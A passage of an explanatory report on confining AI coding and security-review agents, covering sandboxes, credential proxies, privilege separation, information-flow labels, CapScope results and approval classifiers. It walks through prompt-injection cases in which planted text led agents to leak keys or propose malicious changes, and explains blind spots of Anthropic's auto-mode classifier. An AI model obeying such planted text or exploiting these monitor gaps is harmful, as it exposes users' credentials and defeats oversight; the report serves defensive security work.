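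**Limits on time and memory** protect the host from a program that tries to exhaust it and from an ordinary test that never finishes. Anthropic's example allows 2 GB of memory, two processor cores and 100 processes. Ghosh's machines also stop after an hour unless the operator chooses otherwise.

**Only a report leaves the sandbox.** The harness collects one findings file in a fixed format. Whatever reads that file runs outside the sandbox, so a flaw in the reader could defeat the sandbox. Ghosh treats every message from the virtual machine as hostile, limiting its size and rejecting anything malformed. Ghosh also fuzzed the code that handles such input, feeding it odd data to see what breaks, and found nine bugs. The most serious could have sent a real credential to the wrong website. Ghosh fixed all nine.

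After each review, the harness deletes the container or virtual machine and everything in it, including any program the library planted in the scratch directory. The next review starts from the clean image.

Ghosh's system passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks on real virtual machines in 28.5 seconds, including downloading the image and starting up. The checks were scripted attacks, each aimed at one known route, and they covered most of these steps, including the missing network card and the removal of credential files. Ghosh acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the system with a capable agent instructed to escape, and that the first version lacks an extra layer of confinement available for its virtual-machine software. The results show that the design works as specified, but they are much weaker evidence of how it would fare against a determined attacker.

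### What each mechanism shares with the host

Operators can build this sandbox in several ways. The choice matters most if a hostile program attacks the sandbox itself, because the design determines what the program can reach and therefore attack.

Linux namespaces give a program its own view of a machine's files, processes and network connections, and the program cannot reach anything missing from that view. Bubblewrap is a small launcher that starts a program inside new namespaces. Seccomp, a kernel feature, filters the system calls a program makes. Landlock, a newer feature, lets an ordinary program give up access to files and TCP ports. Seatbelt, on macOS, applies a written policy on files and network access to a program and everything it starts.

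A container packages the software that a program needs and confines the program with namespaces, limits on memory and processor use, and usually a seccomp filter. The host's kernel enforces all these restrictions, and the confined program keeps making calls to that kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* points out that a single flaw in a shared kernel can be enough for an escape.

gVisor, which came from Google, puts a substitute in between. According to the gVisor documentation, a component called the Sentry does the work of a kernel for the confined program, and it never passes the program's system calls through to the host. The Sentry is itself an ordinary program, so it has to make some host calls of its own. A hostile program would first have to exploit the Sentry, and would then have only limited access to the real kernel.

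A micro-virtual machine, or micro-VM, is a stripped-down virtual machine with its own kernel. Firecracker is the best-known software for running them. An attacker who takes over the micro-VM's kernel must still break out through the program on the host that runs the virtual machine and imitates devices such as disks. Anthropic cautions that a virtual machine is not automatically safer than gVisor, because its security depends heavily on that program.

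| Mechanism | What it limits | What it still shares with the host | Start-up time listed by Wang and Zheng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Namespaces, through bubblewrap | The files, processes and network a program can see | The kernel | About 30 ms |
| Landlock and seccomp, combined in Sandlock | Files, connections and system calls | The kernel | About 6 ms |
| macOS Seatbelt | Files and network access | The kernel | Not listed |
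| Container (Docker without administrator rights) | The same as namespaces, plus memory and processor use | The kernel | About 300 ms |
| gVisor | Direct contact with the host's kernel | The hardware, and the host calls that the Sentry makes | About 200 ms |
| Micro-VM (Firecracker) | Direct contact with the host's kernel | The hardware, and the program that runs the virtual machine | About 100 ms |

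The start-up times come from *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026), which describes a sandbox built from Landlock and seccomp for agents on developers' machines. Every row of the table carries a residual risk from shared hardware. gVisor's *Resource Model* notes that several sandboxes can share host memory and that this does not rule out side channels, which reveal secrets through indirect traces such as timing.

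Security researchers broadly agree that micro-VMs are stronger than containers. Prasakis (2026) ranks them this way in *SideKernel*, but considers the comparison with Seatbelt unsettled because it depends on which attacks the operator expects. Wang and Zheng recommend a micro-VM over their own product, Sandlock, when one machine runs hostile code for several customers, and they don't intend Sandlock to stop attacks that exploit kernel flaws. This supports Anthropic's advice to run proofs in a virtual machine, and gVisor would be a reasonable substitute. A plain container is less of a risk for a tool that only reads, because an attacker must get a program running before they can exploit the kernel.

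### What confinement costs

Wang and Zheng compared Sandlock with Docker on a Linux workstation by running a trivial command 20 times and taking the median. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds, and Docker took roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock in total. Redis, a widely used database, handled about 75,000 write requests a second both unconfined and in Sandlock, and about 76% of the unconfined rate in Docker. When Sandlock had to check each network message individually, a round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds. Wang and Zheng were testing their own product, and on only one machine. Their benchmark covers only Sandlock and Docker, so the table's other start-up times are rougher guides.

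Start-up time adds more to a security review the more often the harness creates a sandbox. If a review runs 300 commands, each in a new sandbox, Docker's start-up adds about 80 seconds in total and Sandlock's about 2. If the whole review uses one sandbox, start-up takes a fraction of a second with either tool. According to Anthropic, Firecracker can start a virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MB of extra memory, so giving each review its own virtual machine is practical too.

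gVisor's cost falls mostly on programs that open and close many files. Anthropic puts the slowdown at roughly zero for pure computation, about twofold for simple system calls and anywhere from 10 to 200 times in the worst file-heavy cases. Compiling a large project is closer to the file-heavy end than reading it is, so a tool that builds everything may be noticeably slower.

Much of the delay that users notice comes from preparing the environment, not from enforcing the boundary. *Readie* (2026), which describes a faster sandbox for code that agents write, attributes long start-up times to loading the libraries and data that each job needs. The inconvenience of setting up a sandbox may matter more than speed. Prasakis surveyed 68 users of AI coding agents and found that fewer than 40% ran them in a sandbox, with sharing files and setting up the environment among the obstacles. The respondents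 came largely from Prasakis's professional and university circles, and Prasakis treats the result as anecdotal.

### Whether the harness goes inside

The model usually runs on a vendor's servers, so the harness has to send prompts out and receive replies. If the whole harness runs inside the sandbox, the sandbox needs a route to the model, and any hostile program inside can try to use that route. If the harness stays outside and sends only its commands in, the sandbox can run without network access.

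Putting everything inside the sandbox covers more of what the agent does. Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines only shell commands, and Anthropic notes that the agent's own file tools, connected tool servers and hooks (commands that a project or user sets to run automatically) still run directly on the host. It therefore considers the built-in sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work and recommends wrapping the whole process. Wrapping also removes any outside process that can grant exceptions, such as the one in Claude Code. When a command fails because of the sandbox, the model may ask to rerun it outside, subject to the normal permission checks. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* explains how administrators can switch this option off.

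The argument for keeping the harness outside the sandbox is that a hostile program should not run beside anything valuable. According to *Scaling Managed Agents*, Anthropic first ran its hosted agents with the harness, credentials and generated code in a single container. To expose the credentials, an injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic then moved the harness out and made the access tokens unreachable from where generated code runs. This also cut the median wait for a first response by about 60%, because sessions no longer had to wait for a container they might not use. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends the same separation so that approvals, audit logs and recovery data stay on trusted machines. Ghosh adds that a monitor running beside hostile code is unreliable, because that code could kill it or feed it false information.

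Anthropic first ran the agent loop of Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, inside a virtual machine, but any failure during start-up made the product unusable. It then moved the loop out and kept code execution inside. Anthropic reports that this had little effect on security because the virtual machine still limits the code's access to files and the network.

For a service that reviews strangers' code, keeping the harness outside the sandbox is the better design if every tool, including the one that reads files, acts inside the sandbox. The harness still receives text from the sandbox and must handle it as carefully as Ghosh's host handles messages from a virtual machine. A developer with an off-the-shelf agent usually can't separate the harness from the tools, so the practical choice is to run the whole agent in a container or virtual machine and allow it to connect only to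 the model. In both arrangements, the harness sends the files that the model reads to the model vendor's servers, so the code isn't private from the vendor.

### Why files and network both need limits

Sandboxes often restrict files more tightly than network access, or the other way round. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that each restriction is inadequate without the other. If a steered agent can write only to the project folder but can contact any server, it can still read the developer's login keys and send them to an attacker. If it has no network access but can write anywhere on the disk, it can alter a file that a program outside the sandbox will later run, and that program can contact the attacker.

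*Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* treats network isolation as the most fundamental control and does not consider file restrictions inside the agent's working environment essential. The apparent disagreement with Anthropic comes from where the files are located. The agents in that paper run in a separate environment that already keeps them away from the operator's disk, while Anthropic describes an agent on a developer's own computer, where the disk holds all the developer's files. In the confined review above, the copying step provides most of the file isolation, because the operator's files never enter the environment.

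By default, Claude Code's built-in sandbox lets a command write only inside the working folder and contact only approved domains, but the command can read almost the entire computer. If the developer's login keys are on the disk and no rule blocks access to them, only the network limit stops a hostile program from sending them away.

Anthropic reports that this sandbox cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, because the agent no longer has to ask before each command that stays within the limits. Anthropic does not describe how it measured the reduction, and the figure does not directly show how many attacks the sandbox stopped. Fewer prompts can still help security, because people can pay more attention to each one.

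NVIDIA's list of controls is close to Anthropic's argument with one addition. It requires three things:

- Block network connections except to known destinations.
- Block writes outside the active workspace.
- Block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are.

The last rule exists because the project folder can hold settings that start programs outside the sandbox. A steered agent that can edit those settings can escape by changing them and waiting for the next session. NVIDIA would require the user to edit the file by hand, with no option to approve the change through the agent.

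NVIDIA recommends six further controls. It advises blocking reads outside the workspace; confining the whole development environment, including its hooks and tool servers; and giving the sandbox its own kernel through virtualization. It also advises asking for approval every time an action would break the isolation rules, even if an earlier request was approved; supplying secrets from outside the sandbox when a job needs them; and clearing out sandboxes regularly so that code and credentials do not accumulate.

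A read-only copy of the code in a disposable environment satisfies both of NVIDIA's rules on file writes and follows its advice on reading files outside the workspace. Several of NVIDIA's recommendations should be requirements for an AI security tool, because NVIDIA wrote them for developers who mostly work on their own projects, while a security reviewer may open a hostile project on purpose. NVIDIA also excludes inaccurate or manipulated output from its guidance and leaves that risk to the user.

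### Friendly Fire inside the sandbox

In the AI Now Institute's demonstration, a planted program ran on the developer's machine after the agent had judged it harmless. In the confined review, the agent would probably read the same documentation, examine the same program and reach the same conclusion, since the sandbox does not improve its judgment. The program would then start, because a tool that builds and tests code must be able to run programs from the library.

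From that point, what the program could do would depend on the sandbox. The table compares an agent with the developer's full permissions, Claude Code's built-in sandbox on its default settings, and the disposable environment described above. It assumes that the program stays in the sandbox and finds no flaw in it.

| What the planted program might try | No sandbox | Built-in command sandbox | Disposable review sandbox |
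|---|---|---|---|
| Run at all | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the developer's login keys | Yes | Yes, unless a rule excludes them | No, the keys are not there |
| Contact an attacker's server | Yes | Not directly, unless the user has approved it | No |
| Change files elsewhere on the computer | Yes | No | No |
| Change the copy of the library | Yes | Yes | No |
| Remain after the review | Yes | Possibly, in project files it has changed | No |
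| Influence the tool's findings | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the disposable environment, the program could read the library's code, which the attacker already has. It could use up its memory and processor allowance, and the harness would stop it at the time limit. It could not fetch more malicious code or give the attacker a remote session, because it would have no route to the attacker's server. If fifty hunters shared one sandbox, the program could also tamper with the other hunters' scratch files, so each hunter should have its own sandbox.

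A program in the sandbox could still affect the outside world in two ways. Its output goes back to the model, so it can include text that steers the agent, and it can help shape the findings that the harness collects. If the harness ran inside the sandbox, the program could also try to use the harness's connection to the model. An operator can prevent this by keeping the harness outside, but cannot block the program's output without losing the test results.

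The program could also attack the sandbox itself. In a plain container it could try to exploit a flaw in the host's kernel, while in a micro-VM it would have to break the software that runs the virtual machine. The AI Now Institute warns that attackers could escape a sandbox by writing to configuration files, among other techniques. The disposable environment contains none of the host's configuration files, which removes that opportunity, but gVisor or Firecracker could still have flaws.

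The institute's advice would still rule out this review, because the sandbox removes the tool's access to the developer's machine but not its ability to run code, which the tool needs to prove that the bugs it finds are real.

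## Limits on tools, credentials and permissions

Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, but many of an AI security tool's actions don't go through the shell. A tool that reviews pull requests has to fetch them from the code-hosting site, make paid calls to a model and post comments for developers. If an operator sandboxes only the shell, the tools that do these jobs keep whatever permissions the harness has.

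### Two leaks that bypassed the defences

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan, with help from Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, disclosed an attack called Comment and Control. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it worked on three vendors' agents that run on GitHub's build servers. These were Google's Gemini CLI Action, GitHub's Copilot agent and Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, a tool for finding security flaws.

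The attacker only had to write text in a pull request or an issue. The security reviewer ran commands, collected credentials from the server and published them as a security finding or in the job's log. The Gemini agent disclosed a complete API key, a password that programs use to call a service. These two agents started automatically when the text arrived, while a person had to assign the attacker's issue to Copilot. The agents leaked the credentials through GitHub, which they had to be able to reach, so blocking every other destination would not have helped.

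All three vendors confirmed the findings, but Guan was unimpressed by the fixes. Google added warnings to the agent's standing instructions but left the agent's tools unchanged. Anthropic blocked one program, whereas Guan would have limited the reviewer to the tools that a review needs. Guan believes a reworded attack would still work on Anthropic's reviewer but did not attempt a full bypass after the fix. The attack worked on all three products, but SecurityWeek does not report the number of attempts, so its success rate is unclear.

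Microsoft described a narrower gap in June 2026, in the add-on that runs Claude Code on GitHub's servers. To guard against attacks through the shell, Anthropic ran shell commands in a bubblewrap sandbox and removed credentials from their environment variables. But the file-reading tool ran inside the harness's own process, which still held the API key for the model. In a lab test, planted text led the agent to read that key and disclose it. Neither the model's training against revealing credentials nor GitHub's scanner for leaked keys prevented this.

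Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May by making the tool refuse to read certain system files. Microsoft's researchers had first asked an advanced model to probe the add-on from the outside, but it found nothing useful in an hour. They found the flaw after giving the model the add-on's code and directing its search.

An agent can also do harm without disclosing any secret. Microsoft found someone testing attacks on a copy of a large documentation project, where a bot handled new issues. An issue that looked like a feature request led the bot to propose a change that hid a malicious script in a page. If a maintainer had merged the change, the script would have stolen visitors' login sessions. The attacker had no permission to change the project, so they used the bot's permission to propose changes.

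### Least privilege, ambient authority and capabilities

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. For example, a reviewer that only comments needs a token that can read one repository and comment on its pull requests. If the token can also publish releases, the operator has broken the principle even if the reviewer never publishes anything. Bouras and colleagues credit least privilege to Saltzer and Schroeder, whose 1975 paper on computer protection also called for complete mediation, or checking every access. The flaw Microsoft found was a failure of complete mediation, because Anthropic guarded one route to the key and left another open.

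Ambient authority is permission a program has because of where it runs, which lets it act on a resource just by naming it. For example, a program that a developer starts can usually open the developer's login key by giving the file's name. The operating system checks whose account the program is running under, but not whether the program needs the key.

A capability, as Hardy proposed it, is an unforgeable permission. In *LACUNA*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the term for a value in a program, such as a file handle or a network socket, that code must hold to produce a particular effect. A program that receives an open handle to a findings file can write its report there, but cannot use the handle to reach any other file.

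In LACUNA, an agent's model writes its actions as code, which a compiler checks before any of it runs. If the surrounding program has not supplied a network connection, code that tries to use one fails the check. Instructions planted in the input can still lead the model to write such code, but they can't supply the connection it needs to pass.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

The simplest way to stop an agent from disclosing a credential is to keep the credential somewhere the agent cannot read. Anthropic recommends keeping it with the proxy that filters the sandbox's traffic. The agent sends a request without the credential, and the proxy adds it if the destination is on its allowlist.

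Most web traffic is encrypted between the program and the site, so an ordinary proxy cannot add a key to the request. An operator can let the proxy decrypt and re-encrypt the traffic, but must then install the proxy's certificate in the agent's environment so that programs there accept it. Alternatively, the operator can give the agent a custom tool. When the agent calls the tool to fetch a repository, for example, a program outside the sandbox makes the authenticated request.

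The web version of Claude Code takes the second approach for git, the program developers use to track and share changes. Inside the sandbox, git uses a limited credential that identifies the session to the proxy. The proxy verifies that credential and inspects the operation, for example by checking that the agent is pushing only to the branch the user configured. It then attaches the real GitHub token.

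GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents on build servers, where all parts of a job normally share the same secrets. One container holds the key for the model, another holds the keys for connected tools, and the agent runs in a third container with neither. The agent still needs compilers and other software from the host, so GitHub gives it read-only access to the host's files and covers selected folders with empty ones. The flaw Microsoft found probably wouldn't have exposed a key here, because the process that reads files doesn't hold one.

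Because some credentials will leak, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends issuing short-lived credentials that each work for one task and one service. It also warns that ending a task may not cancel its tokens, and that cancelling a token does not stop work already under way. Someone responding to an attack therefore has to end the task and cancel its tokens.

A proxy protects the key from theft but does not stop the agent from misusing it. If planted text leads the agent to send a harmful request to a permitted service, the proxy adds the key to that request. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, with the proxy's allowlist as the only limit on the damage. Checks like Anthropic's check of the destination branch help because they test what the request will do.

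### Separating reading from acting

Operators can also keep hostile text away from the component that decides how to use the tools. Software engineers call the general technique privilege separation. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) traces it to work on operating systems by Provos and colleagues, who split a program into a parent process with access to sensitive functions and child processes that can only send it requests through a narrow interface. Microsoft's sandboxed antivirus engine divides its work similarly.

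*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a design with two language models. The privileged model can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The harness stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, and the privileged model can pass these along by name without seeing their contents.

Suppose a maintainer asks for a summary of a pull request, posted as a comment. The privileged model has seen only this request when it writes a plan:

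1. Fetch the pull request and store it as A.
2. Have the quarantined model summarise A and store the summary as B.
3. Post B as a comment on the same pull request.

An attacker who writes the pull request can influence what B contains. But the attacker can't use the pull request to add a step that collects credentials, because the model that chooses the steps never reads it.

CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, is the best-known implementation of the two-model pattern, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces to a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison. According to Bouras and colleagues, CaMeL runs the plan through a custom interpreter and attaches capabilities, and its evaluation covered web and email agents, not coding agents.

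*Twin Agent* (2026) points out that a plan written in advance cannot use information that appears only during the task, unless the system allows some replanning or limited feedback. This matters much more when hunting for bugs than when summarizing code. A bug hunter may notice an unchecked size field in a function and use it to decide which file to open next, a step nobody could have planned before opening the library. If the quarantined model sends its observations back as free text, the attacker regains a route to the model with the tools.

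*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes another arrangement, in which a planner with few privileges reads the untrusted documents and proposes actions but cannot carry them out. A separate worker carries out the proposals that pass a gate. The worker sees only labelled summaries and extracted fields.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) formally requires a similar division in GitHub's agentic workflows. The agent can read from GitHub but can only record proposed changes, not make them. After it exits, GitHub's ordinary software discards any kind of change the workflow's author did not permit and enforces limits such as three pull requests per run. It also strips secrets and can remove links.

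This suits security reviews better than a fixed plan because the hunter can follow the evidence. But an attacker can influence every proposal, so the operator depends on the gate's rules to reject the harmful ones.

### Tracking where data came from

Information-flow control, a technique from the 1970s, puts labels on data and uses them to decide what a program may do with it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built it into an agent called FIDES. Each piece of data carries a label for who could have written it and another for who may read it. When the agent combines data, the harness combines the labels by these rules:

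- readers of the result = readers of *x* ∩ readers of *y*
- possible writers of the result = writers of *x* ∪ writers of *y*

If Ana, Ben and Cho may read one file, and Ben, Cho and Dee may read another, then only Ben and Cho may read a summary of both. If the same groups could write to the files, any of the four could have influenced the summary.

Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues use two main rules. A call with serious consequences may go ahead only if trusted data led to it. A call that sends data out may go ahead only if every recipient is allowed to read the data. On a private project, the second rule would stop a review agent from quoting confidential code in a comment that an outside contributor can see.

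If the labels are applied naively, everything the agent does after reading a stranger's comment counts as untrusted, and it soon can't do useful work. FIDES reduces this problem by hiding untrusted results in variables and using a quarantined model to answer questions about them. The harness can restrict the answers to a fixed form, such as yes or no. A single yes or no is very unlikely to carry a working injection, so the policy can let the agent act on it, though the attacker may still have determined the answer.

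The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, travel, banking and chat software, with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attacks. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The checks therefore provided the security guarantee, and the variables mostly helped the agent keep working with the checks on.

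The agents completed far fewer tasks with the checks on, even when nobody was attacking. Averaged over the four environments, the basic agent completed about 84% of ordinary tasks without checks and 42% with them, while FIDES completed about 50% with them. With OpenAI's o1 reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the basic agent grew from 8 percentage points to 16. The models tested are old by now, and newer ones would probably handle the variables better. But many of the failures came from the policy working as intended, for example when a banking task required the agent to follow instructions in a file.

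The perfect security score is also partly due to the setup. Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels were correct by construction. Labelling is easier when reviewing a stranger's library, since everything in it is untrusted, but the agent then has almost nothing trusted to act on. Build instructions in a README resemble the banking file, and a strict policy would stop the agent from following them.

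### Fixing permissions before the tool reads anything

Bouras and colleagues built CapScope for coding agents, which have to read untrusted files and act on them. It lets injections reach the model but limits the resulting tool calls. Before any agent opens a file, a separate model call predicts which files and commands the task will need, based on the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. Ordinary code validates the prediction and turns it into a ceiling on what any agent may do during the task. The harness stores the ceiling outside the conversation, so nothing the agents read later can raise it.

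A capability in CapScope is a pair (*e*, φ), where *e* is a type of effect (read, write or execute) and φ is a test of the call's details, such as whether a path lies inside the source folder. The harness allows a tool call with details *a* only if the agent holds a capability with the right *e* for which φ(*a*) is true. Zhao and colleagues would use a slightly different term for this, because CapScope's agents still refer to files by name and the harness looks up their permissions in a table.

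When an agent delegates work, it requests permissions for the subagent. The harness grants (*e*, φ′) only if the ceiling contains some (*e*, φ) such that φ′(*a*) implies φ(*a*) for every *a*, so a grant can never exceed the ceiling. The harness also checks each part of a compound command, so permission to run the tests does not cover another command attached to the test command.

Bouras and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a developer who wants an agent to fix failing login tests. One subagent runs the tests and another edits the code. A contributor has planted a message in the test output telling the reader to replace a signing key in an ordinary source file. A list of forbidden files and commands would allow the edit because nothing about it looks dangerous. A single policy for the whole task would also allow it because the repair requires editing source files. CapScope blocks it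 because the subagent that reads the test output has no permission to write.

The experiment used five small Python projects, each with one bug. The researchers planted a malicious request in one of five places: the README, an instruction file for agents, a reusable prompt file called a skill, a source comment, or the test output. They compared CapScope with three other sets of permissions and ran every combination three times, for a total of 300 runs. Every run used the same four agents: one to coordinate, one to run the tests, one to edit and one to verify. All four used the model qwen3.5-flash.

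| Permissions | Attack took effect | Repair completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The forbidden list made almost no difference, because the attacks used ordinary project operations that it did not mention. The shared policy is the most informative comparison, since the researchers also generated it for each task before any agent read the planted text. CapScope cut successful attacks from 33 to 3, with just as many repairs completed. The model was no better at resisting the planted text under CapScope. It still attempted the attacker's action in 34 of the 75 runs, but the harness blocked it in most of them.

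Seven of CapScope's repairs failed. In two, the initial prediction left out permission to edit the source code. In two others, the test runner worked out the right edit, but the agents never passed it to the agent that could make it. The remaining three fixed the bug but then ran out of time. Some of the extra time came from repeated attempts after a refusal, and five runs hit the 15-minute limit. The median run took 208 seconds, well below the mean.

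All three successful attacks came through the instruction file, which the harness loads automatically. Bouras and colleagues explain that some permission grants were wider than the subtask needed. In other cases, planted text influenced how the coordinator described a subtask, and the harness then granted the permission the attacker wanted, which was within the allowed ceiling.

These results come from small repairs and one inexpensive model, with only three trials of each combination. Predicting permissions should be harder for a bug hunt than for a one-line fix. The experiment also excluded attacks through file names, which matter in security work because whoever writes a hostile library chooses the names that the prediction depends on.

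CapScope also needs a sandbox around it, because a permitted test command still runs the author's code. Its read limits apply only to the dedicated file tool, so a permitted search command can look elsewhere on the disk. Microsoft found the reverse gap in Claude Code's add-on, where the shell was guarded but the file tool was not.

### A pull-request reviewer, worked through

One rule of thumb helps an operator decide which of these designs a tool needs. Willison (2025) warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can use the untrusted content to steer such an agent into sending the private data out.

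Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. It says that an agent should have at most two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

A person or another reliable check should supervise any agent that needs all three properties. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes changing things as well as sending data. An agent may also switch configurations during a session. For example, it may browse the internet and then permanently lose its outside connection before it opens internal systems.

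A pull-request reviewer that runs in one process with ordinary credentials has all three properties. The table shows how each design changes that.

| Design | Reads untrusted text | Holds secrets | Can send data or change things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one process | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keys in an outside proxy | Yes | No keys, but it can read any private code it reviews | Yes, through permitted services |
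| Quarantined reader and privileged actor | Reader only | Actor holds the keys; reader sees the code under review | Actor only, following a plan made beforehand |
| Information-flow labels | Yes | Yes | Only when the labels satisfy the policy |
| CapScope | Yes | Yes, unless a sandbox hides them | Only agents with a matching permission |
| GitHub's vetted writes | Yes | No keys, but it can read any private code it reviews | Only changes that pass the checks |

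On a public project, the proxy is enough to satisfy both rules. The code is already public, so once the reviewer can't access the keys, it has nothing private to disclose and could run with only A and C.

The problem is harder in a private project where the reviewer has to read confidential code to judge a contractor's change and the contractor can see the reviewer's comments. Keeping the keys in a proxy leaves all three properties in place, because the code itself is the secret. The two-model design keeps the contractor's text from redirecting the actor, but the posted summary could still include confidential code. The information-flow labels address this case directly if someone has correctly recorded who may read the code. Otherwise, the operator could send the comments only to employees, so that the contractor can't see them.

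The Rule of Two can understate the risk from agents that hold no secrets. Meta writes that an injection against an agent with only A and C would have no meaningful impact, but the bot that Microsoft observed needed no private data to propose a malicious change to a documentation site. An operator could make the rule cover this case by counting the repository as a sensitive system, but someone checking only for passwords and private files would approve the bot. Meta does say that the rule supplements least privilege rather than replacing it, and that it doesn't cover less severe results such as misinformation in the agent's answer.

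### The authority the task needs

Every design here has to leave the tool enough authority to do its job, and an attacker who steers the tool can use that authority. In OpenAI's example, an agent fixing a bug in a private repository may run approved tests and open a draft pull request, but repository rules prevent it from merging the change. Planted text can still make the agent waste time or propose a harmful fix. OpenAI suggests judging an agent by the most serious effect it can complete before someone or something else has to decide independently, which in this example is submitting a bad proposal for review.

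CapScope would allow the signing-key attack if the planted text reached the subagent that is allowed to edit that folder. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that a permitted read followed by a permitted write can still move data to the wrong place. Narrower permissions reduce these opportunities, but the editing subagent still needs write access to some files.

An AI code reviewer must be allowed to report what it finds. In one of Costa and colleagues' examples, an email in the user's inbox contains instructions to produce an empty summary. FIDES's basic policy would still send that summary, because the attacker changed only its contents and not the steps that produced it. A stricter policy that required trusted contents would stop it, but a code reviewer could then report almost nothing about a stranger's pull request. Without that requirement, if the pull request steers the quarantined model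 into reporting no problems, the harness will post that report with the operator's credentials.

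## Approval of risky actions by people and by classifiers

An operator cannot decide every permission in advance. An AI security tool may need to download a package that isn't listed in a library's build files, or open a pull request with a proposed fix. Whether these actions are safe depends on the package, the repository and what the user wanted. For such cases, many harnesses have an approval gate, where a person or a classifier approves or rejects each proposed action.

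A person or classifier that reviews each request can allow a useful one and stop a harmful one of the same kind, whereas a sandbox refuses the whole class of actions. But an attacker can get a harmful request approved by making it look useful. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* separates sandboxing from approval for Codex. The operating system limits what Codex can touch, and an approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask.

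### Approval fatigue

For most of the short history of coding agents, users approved each command themselves. People who get dozens of these requests a day tend to stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

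A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. But users also took steps to avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff let Codex run any command beginning with "python", which permits almost anything.

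Anthropic also tested people's judgment directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the classifier that now replaces most of Claude Code's prompts, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

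The testers were also a poor backup for the classifier. Of the 116 commands that it let through, they stopped only six.

The testers were not working on their own projects and risked nothing by making a mistake, so an engineer about to change a live database would probably do better. Anthropic, which sells the classifier, tested it on obviously dangerous commands, which are the easiest kind for a classifier to refuse. The decline over a session may also have more than one cause, since the testers who reached fifty prompts may have been the fastest to click. Even so, fresh reviewers had a success rate of 17%, which is too low for fatigue to be the whole problem.

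Evidence from real use is consistent with this but weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### How auto mode decides

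Auto mode checks both what Claude reads and what it tries to do. When a tool returns a file, a web page or a command's output, a detector scans it for planted instructions. If the detector finds something suspicious, the agent receives the text with a warning added.

The harness then allows tool calls that only read or search, and calls that the user's narrow rules permit. It also lets the agent write and edit files inside the project folder, because developers can review those changes later through version control. It sends all other calls to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the creation of subagents.

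The classifier is itself a language model (Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it in March). It first makes a quick decision, leaning towards blocking. If it decides to block, it considers the same material again with step-by-step reasoning. In Anthropic's tests, the quick pass alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. The second pass cut that to 0.4% but also let more dangerous calls through.

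Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but withholds the agent's explanations and the output of its tools. Without the explanations, a misguided agent cannot argue for its own action. Withholding tool output matters more for security reviews, because hostile files reach the agent through that output. If a planted note tells the agent to send a file of passwords to a website, the classifier doesn't receive the note, but it does receive the agent's request to send the passwords, which the user never asked for.

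Anthropic found that adding the explanations and tool output to the classifier's input made it worse at catching overreaching actions. The classifier caught the most when given only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

Under this design, the classifier cannot check facts that appear only in tool output. If the agent asks to cancel a computing job by its number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up. A program that came with a hostile library poses a similar problem. The classifier can examine a script that the agent wrote during the session, because the script's text is in the tool calls, but it would normally receive a script from the library only as a name in a command. This makes it less surprising that the planted program in Friendly Fire got past Anthropic's classifier, though it got past OpenAI's too.

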